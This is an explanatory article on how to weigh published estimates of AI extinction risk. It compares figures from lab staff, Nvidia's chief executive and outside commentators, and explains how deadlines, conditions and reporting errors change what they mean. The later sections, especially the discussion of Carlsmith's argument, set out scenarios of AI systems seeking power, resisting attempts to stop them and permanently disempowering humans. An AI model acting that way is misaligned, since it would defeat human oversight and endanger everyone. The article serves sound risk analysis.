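# Expert estimates of AI extinction risk: how to weigh the numbers of those who build the models against those of outsiders

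## The estimates and the people who gave them

An estimate of AI extinction risk, which people in the field call p(doom), is a person's own probability that artificial intelligence will kill all humans or cause a catastrophe of similar severity. Prominent published estimates range from zero to 99.99 percent. They come from staff and heads of the companies that train the most capable models, the head of the company that supplies most of the chips for those models, and academics and critics who work for neither. No experiment can check these estimates in advance, so readers who want to use one have to consider who gave it, exactly what they said, and how they could know.

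### The exchange of September 2026

For years these numbers circulated mostly among specialists. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported the news the next day. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the following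 day.

Coxon's post put no probability on the outcome. He was reporting what his colleagues believed, and "could" might mean a probability of one in two or one in ten thousand. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile in Hindustan Times, reports that he believed he had only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and was not resigning. He wrote in reply, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dates the reply to the same Tuesday, but The Next Web's *An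 Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dates it a day later.

Hubinger attached two caveats. The estimate was personal, and Anthropic has not adopted it, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* spells out. He also wrote, referring to Anthropic's latest Risk Report, "I think the risk from present models is low." His worry was a future system. This second caveat is sincere enough, but it refers to a scale on which Anthropic had just raised its rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that less than a month earlier the company had raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

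A second current researcher backed Coxon that week. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) includes no percentage estimate from him.

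Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, replied in an interview with CBS News on Friday 18 September. *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (2026), a syndicated report run by NDTV Profit, quotes him as saying "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and "There is a 0% chance it's going to be the end of the world." He also said that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and had no basis in science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He did not side with President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that Huang did suspect "ulterior reasons" behind the warnings.

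Huang's estimate of zero covers the period to Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, but not the rest of Hubinger's period, which runs to 2036. Huang had also dismissed the risk more generally in July 2026, when he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in the interview behind Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. He was less definite in an earlier interview. TechSpot reported that he said nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives and did not directly answer a question about Elon Musk's 20 percent estimate.

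### What the words mean

Hubinger's ten percent is a subjective probability, a statement of how strongly one person expects something. It differs from the accident rate of an airliner, which an analyst can count from past flights. Betting odds are the usual way to give such a number a definite meaning. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* takes a sports match as its example: someone who gives a team a 20 percent chance might bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never met before. In general a probability p corresponds to fair odds of (1 − p) to p against the event. Ten percent is 9 to 1 against. A probability of 99.99 percent is 9,999 to 1 in favour. (Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out, so here the bet is only a device for making people state what they think.)

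A person who literally gave an event a probability of zero would not bet a penny on it for any prize, and no evidence could change their mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the starting figure, and zero times anything is zero. Huang was presumably using "0% chance" as people do in conversation, to mean "certainly not". People who give higher figures may also be speaking loosely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, though its readers would never board a plane with those odds of crashing.

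Superintelligence means an AI system that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to human intentions and values, and keeping it that way as it grows more capable. Hubinger's fear involves both, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over most of the work of developing the next, stronger generation of AI. In June 2026 Anthropic's research arm warned that AI development could be heading toward this, and disclosed that Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, Tom's Hardware reported. If self-improvement outpaces alignment research, people could end up with a system they can neither understand nor correct. Marks described the available techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which is well short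 of reliable control.

Experts discuss two broad routes to catastrophe. One is loss of control, and the other is deliberate misuse, such as using a powerful model to make a biological weapon. Optimists reply that people and governments have usually noticed such dangers and fixed them in time, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* sets out the concerns and the optimists' replies for a general reader.

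The "p" in p(doom) stands for probability, but people have never agreed on what "doom" means. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason in explicit probabilities. AI researchers adopted it as a half-joking shorthand. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to give their own figures in public.

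### Prominent estimates

Estimates like these change as people repeat them. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article reports that Anthropic's researchers put the danger at more than 10 percent "this decade", which shortens Hubinger's ten years to about four. The article itself gives his period correctly. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) adds the condition that stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown fails to arrive, but the post as quoted by Fox LA doesn't include it. The same article attributes a 70 percent estimate, on that condition, to Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI. Because the summary changed the period of Hubinger's estimate, it would be unwise to rely on Williams's figure without his exact words.

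Most of the other estimates can be traced to the speaker's own words, or at least to the occasion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his figure directly to Axios. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes the scientist Geoffrey Hinton from a CNN broadcast and Yann LeCun from a post on X. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence, has a larger collection of dated quotations. The page is useful for wording but poor as a sample, since everyone quoted had signed a public statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. It also lists some people under jobs they took later. In 2023, Jan Leike was at OpenAI, not yet at Anthropic, and Paul Christiano was running a small research nonprofit and had not yet joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. The positions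 given below are the ones people held when they spoke.

| Speaker and position at the time | Date and occasion | Wording or figure | Group | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Science, Anthropic | September 2026, post on X | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | Builder | Fox LA |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | 2025, to Axios | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Builder | Axios |
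| Jan Leike, alignment researcher, OpenAI | 2023, interview | More than 10% and less than 90%: "probably the range I would give too" | Builder | If Anyone Builds It |
| Shane Legg, co-founder, DeepMind | 2011, interview | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this" | Builder | If Anyone Builds It |
| Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | September 2026, to Axios | No number: "we are just sailing in unknown waters" | Builder | Scribner |
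| Elon Musk, owner of the lab that makes Grok | Undated | Around 20%, in paraphrase | Builder, with reservations | Scribner |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive, Nvidia | 18 September 2026, CBS News | A "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030 | Hardware supplier | NDTV Profit |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, formerly at Google | 12 August 2026, CNN | 10–20%, with the remark that such figures are "just making a wild guess" | Outside commentator, formerly a builder | Scribner |
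| Yoshua Bengio, academic, Turing Award winner | 2023 | "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | Outside commentator | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, head of a research nonprofit | 2023 | 20% that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI | Outside commentator, formerly a builder | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dan Hendrycks, director, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | "p(doom) > 80%", up from about 20% two years before | Outside commentator | If Anyone Builds It |
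| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | Undated, reported September 2026 | 99.99% | Outside commentator | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, founder, AMI Labs | Post on X, reported September 2026 | No number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Outside commentator, with reservations | Scribner |

The evidence for Musk's estimate is the weakest. Axios gives it as "around 20%" in one article and "as high as 20%" in another, and neither quotes his full sentence. Amodei's estimate is better documented, but "really, really badly" doesn't specify whether anyone dies. Scribner attributes to him a range of 10 to 25 percent for a "catastrophic outcome". Hinton's 2026 range seems inconsistent with the "more than 50 percent" he gave in 2024. After Hubinger's post, Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic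 researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Some heads of laboratories warn without giving a figure, as Altman did with "unknown waters". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is another example. In an essay published on 6 September 2026, he said that the company's internal results had made him more confident that AI progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He called a race towards it risky and favoured binding rules to slow the pace, but the press accounts include no probability from him. Legg at least explained his reluctance in 2011, and his "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is almost as informative as Leike's range twelve years later. When someone gives no number, that is therefore weak evidence that their estimate is low.

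### Three groups of speakers

Builders are people who train, study or run frontier models, the most capable of their time, at a company that develops them. Coxon worked on pretraining, Hubinger studies how models might go wrong, and Amodei runs the company that employed them both. Though their jobs differ, builders all have access to models and test results before the public does.

Hardware suppliers sell the chips that others use to train and run their models. Huang is the only supplier in the table, so his estimate of zero is very weak evidence of what chip engineers think. Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives Huang close commercial contact with the builders, but he may not have seen their unreleased models.

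Outside commentators, who have no access to unreleased frontier models, are the most mixed group. Bengio gives 20 percent, Yampolskiy gives near certainty, and many others, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, give no number at all. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and he later invited Gowers onto the advisory panel of his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he accepted because he did not really know how worried he ought to be. Until recently he had worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. Most readers of these estimates are in roughly the same position.

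Several of the best-known people who gave estimates are hard to class as builders or outsiders. Hinton helped invent the methods behind current models and worked at Google until 2023, but he has left industry and no longer sees the laboratories' unpublished work. He counts here as an outsider with a builder's training. LeCun builds AI at his own company, but of a different kind, because he regards the large language models of Anthropic and OpenAI as the wrong road to human-level intelligence. His work gives him technical grounds for an opinion about those models but no access to them. Musk counts as a builder because he owns a laboratory. He can presumably see whatever it finds, but he is an industrialist with many other businesses, and he gave his figure without explaining how he reached it.

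Others have moved between the groups, so the date of an estimate matters as much as the name attached to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a prominent critic of the AI companies, still worked at OpenAI when he put the probability of doom at 70 percent in 2023. Coxon became an outsider on the day he posted, when his knowledge of two laboratories was still current, but that knowledge will now go out of date. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI. He was at a nonprofit when he gave his 20 percent estimate, then went into government, and joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. He wrote that week that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it."

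## What each number is a probability of

Christiano's warning, unlike Hubinger's, is conditional. The next sentence of his post, which Axios also quotes, adds a second condition: "If that happens then most people could die." He gave no date, and he wrote of most people dying, whereas Hubinger wrote of all. To compare the warning with Hubinger's 10 percent, a reader would have to guess how likely people are to build superintelligence without better alignment, how likely a loss of control is to kill everyone, and by when.

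An estimate of AI risk has three parts besides the percentage: an event, a deadline and a condition. The event is the outcome the speaker has in mind, the deadline is the date by which it would have to happen, and the condition is anything the speaker takes as given, such as rapid progress or a lack of new laws. Speakers often leave out one or two of these, and listeners then fill in their own assumptions.

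### Three estimates side by side

| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated | More than 10% |
| Huang | "The end of the world" | 2030 | None stated | 0% |
| Amodei | The future of AI goes "really, really badly" | None | None stated with the figure | 25% |

Hubinger's estimate covers the narrowest event, human extinction alone. It excludes a catastrophe that kills nine people in ten and a world in which everyone lives under the permanent control of machines. His probability for "extinction or something about as bad" must be at least as high, since adding outcomes to an event cannot make it less likely. His colleague Samuel Marks used the wider event. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes him as writing of "human extinction (or similarly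 bad outcomes)", which he thought possible in the next few years.

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 percent" gives only a lower bound, so his private estimate could be 11 percent or 60. He also did not explain how AI would kill everyone, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. He said he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, but people could misuse such a system or lose control of it, and he didn't say whether his figure covers both.

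Amodei's figure covers a much wider event. He gave it on stage at a conference in Washington in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave 25 percent for things going "really, really badly" and 75 percent for their going "really, really well". Those figures add up to 100, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future, and he can hardly have meant that. His answer looks like a rough division of the future into good and bad, so reading it as a measured probability of human extinction would be a mistake.

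TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets Amodei's 25 percent as including badly misused AI and threats to the systems that hold society together, as well as existential risks. This interpretation fits his other statements. In July 2023 he spoke of a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent that "this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). When an interviewer in 2026 described his range of 10 to 25 percent as the chance of civilisational collapse, he did not object. He attributed the risk to the technology combined with a world of many countries and many competing companies, so his estimate seems to include war and misuse.

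These figures don't show whether Amodei or Hubinger is more worried. One person could hold both estimates, giving 12 percent to extinction and another 13 percent to disasters that people survive. The same caution applies to a chart in Scribner's article, based on a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It puts the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent, which appears to be an average of the experts' answers. That is twice the low end of Hubinger's estimate in about half the time, but "catastrophic harm" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction.

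Even writers who sort opinions with some care put different outcomes under one name. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, define an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then either die out or lose its power for good. For many purposes that grouping is reasonable, since both outcomes are permanent. But someone who believes that machines will rule over living people belongs to the extinction doctrine while giving a low probability to extinction. (Question wording has a similar effect on the answers in surveys.)

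### How much of the risk falls before 2030

Hubinger's ten-year period is more than twice as long as Huang's. If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10 percent and the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving all ten years is 0.9, so the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent. From early September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so the risk in that time is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4 percent. If "the end of the decade" means the end of 2029, as it does for many people, the figure is 3.4 percent.

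Few people in this debate believe the risk is constant, though. The table below keeps the ten-year total at 10 percent and changes only how the risk is spread across the years.

| How the yearly risk changes | Risk to the end of 2030 | Added by September 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| Stays constant | 4.4% | 5.6 points |
| Doubles every two years | 1.2% | 8.8 points |
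| Doubles every year | 0.2% | 9.8 points |

Two people can both say "10 percent within the next decade" even if one expects the risk to double every year and the other expects it to halve. Their answers to the question Huang was answering would differ by a factor of almost fifty.

Builders' statements support the view that the yearly risk rises, at least at first. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. Coxon went further, saying on CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction," according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He thought current models could do a lot of damage to infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction. If that is right, the yearly risk starts near zero and grows as models become more capable.

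Coxon was less reassuring about how soon the risk would grow. He told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic regarded the next year or two as "crunch time". On that view, much of the danger comes before 2030, and the risk would rise and then fall over ten years rather than climb steadily. A forecaster who sets a deadline also has to decide whether the loss of control or the extinction must happen before it. If people lost control of an AI system in 2028 and the last of them died in 2034, the decisive event would fall inside Huang's period and the extinction outside it.

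Some of the gap between 10 percent and zero therefore comes from the dates the estimates cover. If Hubinger expects the risk to double every year, his estimate to the end of 2030 is about one in 500, and calling that "zero" in a television interview is heavy rounding but not absurd. If he shares Coxon's sense of timing, his estimate for the same period is several percent, which is too high to round to Huang's zero.

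Huang and Hubinger would still disagree if both had spoken about 2036, because they also differ on whether people will be able to control very capable AI. Huang has called the idea of AI ending humanity nonsense, without giving a date. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end in 2030*, a Bloomberg report, adds that he had been telling audiences that people can manage AI safely. It also quotes him as saying that the industry should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else", though without shipping unsafe products. Hubinger believes that his own company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

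### Estimates that depend on something else

A conditional estimate is a probability given that something else happens first. Take an invented forecaster who gives extinction a 10 percent chance if AI progress is rapid and a 2 percent chance if it is slow, and who thinks rapid progress has a 25 percent chance. Her overall estimate weights each figure by the chance of its condition:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%.

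A newspaper could truthfully quote the same expert as giving 10 percent, 4 percent or 2 percent, as long as it also printed the condition attached to each number. Without the conditions, she would seem to have changed her mind between interviews.

Suppose a colleague agrees with her about the danger in each case but thinks rapid progress has a 75 percent chance. His overall estimate is 8 percent, twice hers. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, which is easier to check than how dangerous it is. If a year of rapid progress persuades her to adopt his 75 percent, her estimate will also double, even though she has learned nothing new about how advanced AI behaves. Old estimates therefore need care, because a low figure from 2022 may have rested on an expectation of slow progress that the forecaster has since given up.

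The taxonomy by Amadori and colleagues separates two reasons for a low estimate. Adherents of what they call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without becoming powerful enough to end civilisation. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon but doubt that it will cause extinction, because they expect whoever builds it first to keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Huang's optimism does not seem to come from doubts about progress. According to a headline carried in Fox Business's report on Hubinger's post, he has declared that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most human tasks, has already arrived, so his case has to rest on people's ability to control it.

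Amodei's written warnings are more conditional than his figure. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned in a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI of damage to civilisation "absent smart, speedy intervention". The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes a passage in which Amodei says that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, and that he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". A reader should not attach the 25 percent from the conference to the scenarios in the essay, because he declined to put a likelihood on them.

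Government action may be the most important unstated condition in these estimates. Under an article by the political writer Richard Hanania about how outsiders should treat the numbers, one reader comments that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for the possibility that governments will ban or curb the technology. Another adds that if forecasters expect regulation to prevent disaster, their low numbers are no argument against regulating. Neither reader shows how many forecasters think this way, but the logic is sound. In a second invented example, a forecaster puts the risk at 12 percent if governments do nothing and 2 percent if they regulate well, and thinks they have an 80 percent chance of regulating well. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2%, which is again 4 percent. If a minister decides that 4 percent is tolerable and drops the bill to regulate, the risk by her reckoning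 rises towards 12 percent.

Huang doesn't think his estimate of zero depends on new laws. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wants governments to rely on existing ones. Hubinger stated no condition. An estimate without one is usually read as the speaker's overall figure, with the chances of regulation, a slowdown or a research breakthrough already averaged in. On that reading, Hubinger would give a higher number for a world in which nobody acts. Amodei has said that 25 percent is too high and that Anthropic is trying to bring it much lower, so it is unclear how much success he had already allowed for.

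### What a zero means

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, not even an AI system visibly escaping control, but strong evidence can quickly raise a tiny one. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely that evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Someone who starts at one in 10,000 has odds of 1 to 9,999. If they then see something that is 100 times more likely if catastrophe is coming, their odds become 100 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises the probability to about 50 percent.

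Scoring rules give another reason to avoid a literal zero. Forecasters often use the logarithmic score, which sets a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what actually happened. If an event happens, the penalty is 2.3 for a forecaster who gave it 10 percent, 9.2 for one who gave it one in 10,000, and infinite for one who gave it zero. If the event does not happen, the penalties are 0.105, 0.0001 and zero. Saying "zero" instead of "one in 10,000" therefore lowers the penalty by only 0.0001 if the event does not happen, but makes it infinite if the event does. Nobody could score the forecasts after human extinction, but the rule still shows what an honest and careful forecaster should be willing to say. A single zero also makes some kinds of average, such as the geometric mean, equal zero regardless of the other forecasts.

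Huang almost certainly didn't mean his zero literally. He was speaking on television about a date four years away, and his full remark began "However it's characterised", which suggests he was dismissing a slogan. The fair reading is that he considers the risk by 2030 too small to affect any decision. Coxon's own evidence about current models makes that opinion defensible for the next year or so, but more contestable for 2029.

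But on the ordinary reading, Huang's zero means "negligible," which is too vague to use in a calculation. It might mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. With eight billion lives at risk, the expected loss would be eight million lives in the first case and eight in the second. Readers can learn from the zero which side Huang is on, but little about how sure he is.

Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent estimate leaves a one-in-10,000 chance that he is wrong, so evidence could in principle change his mind. But Scribner reports the estimate without a deadline, so there is no date by which it could be shown to be wrong.

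### How reports changed the September estimates

Hubinger's estimate is one short sentence, but reporters altered every part of it. The most common error was to shorten the deadline. The Los Angeles Times summary changed ten years to "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a critique of the false precision of such numbers, quotes Hubinger's post correctly but a few lines later describes it as a chance of more than 10 percent "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The essay also defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei's 10 to 25 percent under that heading, although his estimate covers more than extinction.

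People probably make this mistake because "within the next decade" sounds like "this decade", and because Coxon had written "by the end of the decade" the same week. If Hubinger had given 10 percent for the period to the end of 2030, the same yearly risk would come to about 22 percent over ten years, more than double the 10 percent he gave for that period. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* avoided the error by leaving out the deadline, but its readers could not tell whether the figure covered a decade or a century.

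Other outlets attributed the estimate to the wrong person. The Canadian newspaper L'Express reported that Coxon had put the probability at 10 percent within ten years. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, has the wrong speaker and the wrong period, though the summary beneath it has both right. Briefly's *Shut It Down* also confused the two men, naming Hubinger and printing his picture but calling him a former employee. The confusion matters when weighing the estimate, because a man who has just resigned in protest and a man who still runs a research team at the company have different reasons to speak and different things to lose.

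The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed Hubinger's personal estimate to Anthropic. Its list of key facts has him saying that "Anthropic estimates" the risk at more than 10 percent, but the news agency text below the list correctly presents the estimate as his own. A company's estimate would suggest that colleagues had reviewed the evidence and management had approved the figure, and Hubinger described no such process.

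A report of an estimate can also add a condition that the expert did not state. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate and wrote that the danger applied "without proper safeguards". The addition is understandable, because Hubinger did complain that no plan for alignment exists, but it changes an overall estimate into a conditional one and implies that his overall estimate would be lower than 10 percent.

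CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* subtly changes Hubinger's meaning by combining his two sentences, as several other outlets also did. Read literally, a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is the probability that AI becomes capable of it, which is higher than the probability that it does so. Hubinger used "could" in the first sentence and gave the percentage in the second, so the natural reading is that he meant the probability that AI actually kills everyone.

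The Straits Times also dropped the deadline from Huang's claim. It quotes him only on 2030 but begins by reporting that, according to him, AI "does not pose an extinction risk to humanity". Revell kept the deadline. The broader version matches what Huang had said in July, so it may not misrepresent him, but the September interview supports only the claim about 2030.

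## Which skills bear on the question

Even when an estimate's event, deadline and condition are clear, a reader has to judge whether the speaker knows enough to make it. Huang, Hinton and Hubinger are all experts in some field, but no one has studied everything that would have to happen for AI to kill all humans.

### Skill and access

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Knowing more than most people is not enough, because most people may know almost nothing. Goldman compares the choice between experts to a juror's choice between eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Working inside an AI laboratory is like being at the scene, and skill is like eyesight.

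People often confuse skill with access to unpublished knowledge when they talk about "insiders". Such knowledge may be a good reason to trust builders, but it is a separate reason from skill. A lawyer at an AI company may hear of incidents that never become public and have no idea what they imply about the next model. A retired researcher may be able to interpret those incidents but never hear of them. Coxon lost his access on the day he resigned but kept his skill.

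Goldman also distinguishes knowing the answers in a field from knowing the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who has only the second kind of knowledge is an expert in a weak sense. Many people know the arguments about extinction from AI, but nobody can show that they have the right answer, so weak expertise is the only kind anyone can demonstrate. Ballantyne's definition in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is easier to use here because a reader can check whether someone meets it without knowing who is right. An expert needs enough relevant evidence and enough skill to evaluate it, so Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were wrong.

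### Five kinds of evidence for a layperson

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

He thinks track records may be the best of these. His example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Few people can assess it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Extinction estimates can't be checked this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check them, and if everyone is alive in 2036, "more than 10 percent" could still have been a reasonable estimate. Forecasters do have records on smaller, shorter-term questions,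 which help somewhat.

Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose one expert believes a claim H and a second agrees. Goldman shows that the second opinion adds evidence only if

P(second believes H | first believes H, H true) > P(second believes H | first believes H, H false).

A disciple who repeats whatever his guru thinks would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so his agreement is not evidence that the guru is right. Marks and Hubinger work at the same company, and Marks's agreement is useful only to the extent that he would have noticed if his colleagues were wrong. Experts don't agree much on extinction risk, though. As Hanania points out, an outsider can generally trust a consensus, but one set of expert estimates from 2022 ranged from 0.1 percent to 100 percent, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

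Credentials help with parts of the question. Hinton's Nobel Prize and Bengio's Turing Award are evidence of their expertise in machine learning, but no comparable qualification exists for judging whether civilisation would survive a superintelligence.

Experts' financial interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But bias settles which expert to trust only when one has it and the other doesn't. It doesn't settle the choice between Huang and the builders, because he sells chips, they sell models, and so both have a financial interest in AI.

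That leaves the arguments, whose technical claims a layperson usually can't check. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns that a quick, smooth manner proves little, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too. Huang does poorly on this test. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), thinks Huang is a genuine optimist but says he would be more credible if he addressed people's fears and explained why they should be less afraid. A builder who posts a percentage without an argument has the same weakness.

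A reader needs some knowledge even to follow an exchange, because he has to recognise whether a speaker has answered an objection or changed the subject. Knowing what steps the argument needs makes this easier.

### The chain from capable systems to extinction

For AI to kill everyone through loss of control, four things have to happen: people build systems far more capable than themselves, the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, attempts to stop them fail, and every human dies as a result. Deliberate misuse would involve different steps, since a person would supply the harmful aim.

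In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith worked through a chain of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. His central idea is that power helps with almost any aim, so a system with a faulty aim may try to get and keep power. Unlike a leaking reactor, such a system would work against the people trying to fix the problem.

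Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier steps had come true. The last column of the table, which is not his, matches each step with the skills that seem most relevant.

| Step | Probability | Running product | Relevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | Model research, chip design, forecasting |
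| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Economics, business, model research |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Alignment research |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Alignment research, security, study of institutions |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Security, military studies, study of institutions |
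| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Moral philosophy |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. He claimed little precision. When he entered low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

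Carlsmith also worried that dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability, because people hesitate to give any one step a very high probability. They may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. As a check, he redid the calculation with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, since by then he was used to thinking in six steps. He would also have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that bypass his steps.

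Carlsmith's six steps don't include extinction. The last step judges that it would be a disaster for humans to lose power permanently, but people could survive that. To estimate the chance of extinction, a reader has to multiply Carlsmith's 5.4 percent for permanent loss of power by the chance that such a loss kills everyone. The result is 2.7 percent if that chance is one in two, and about 0.5 percent if it is one in ten.

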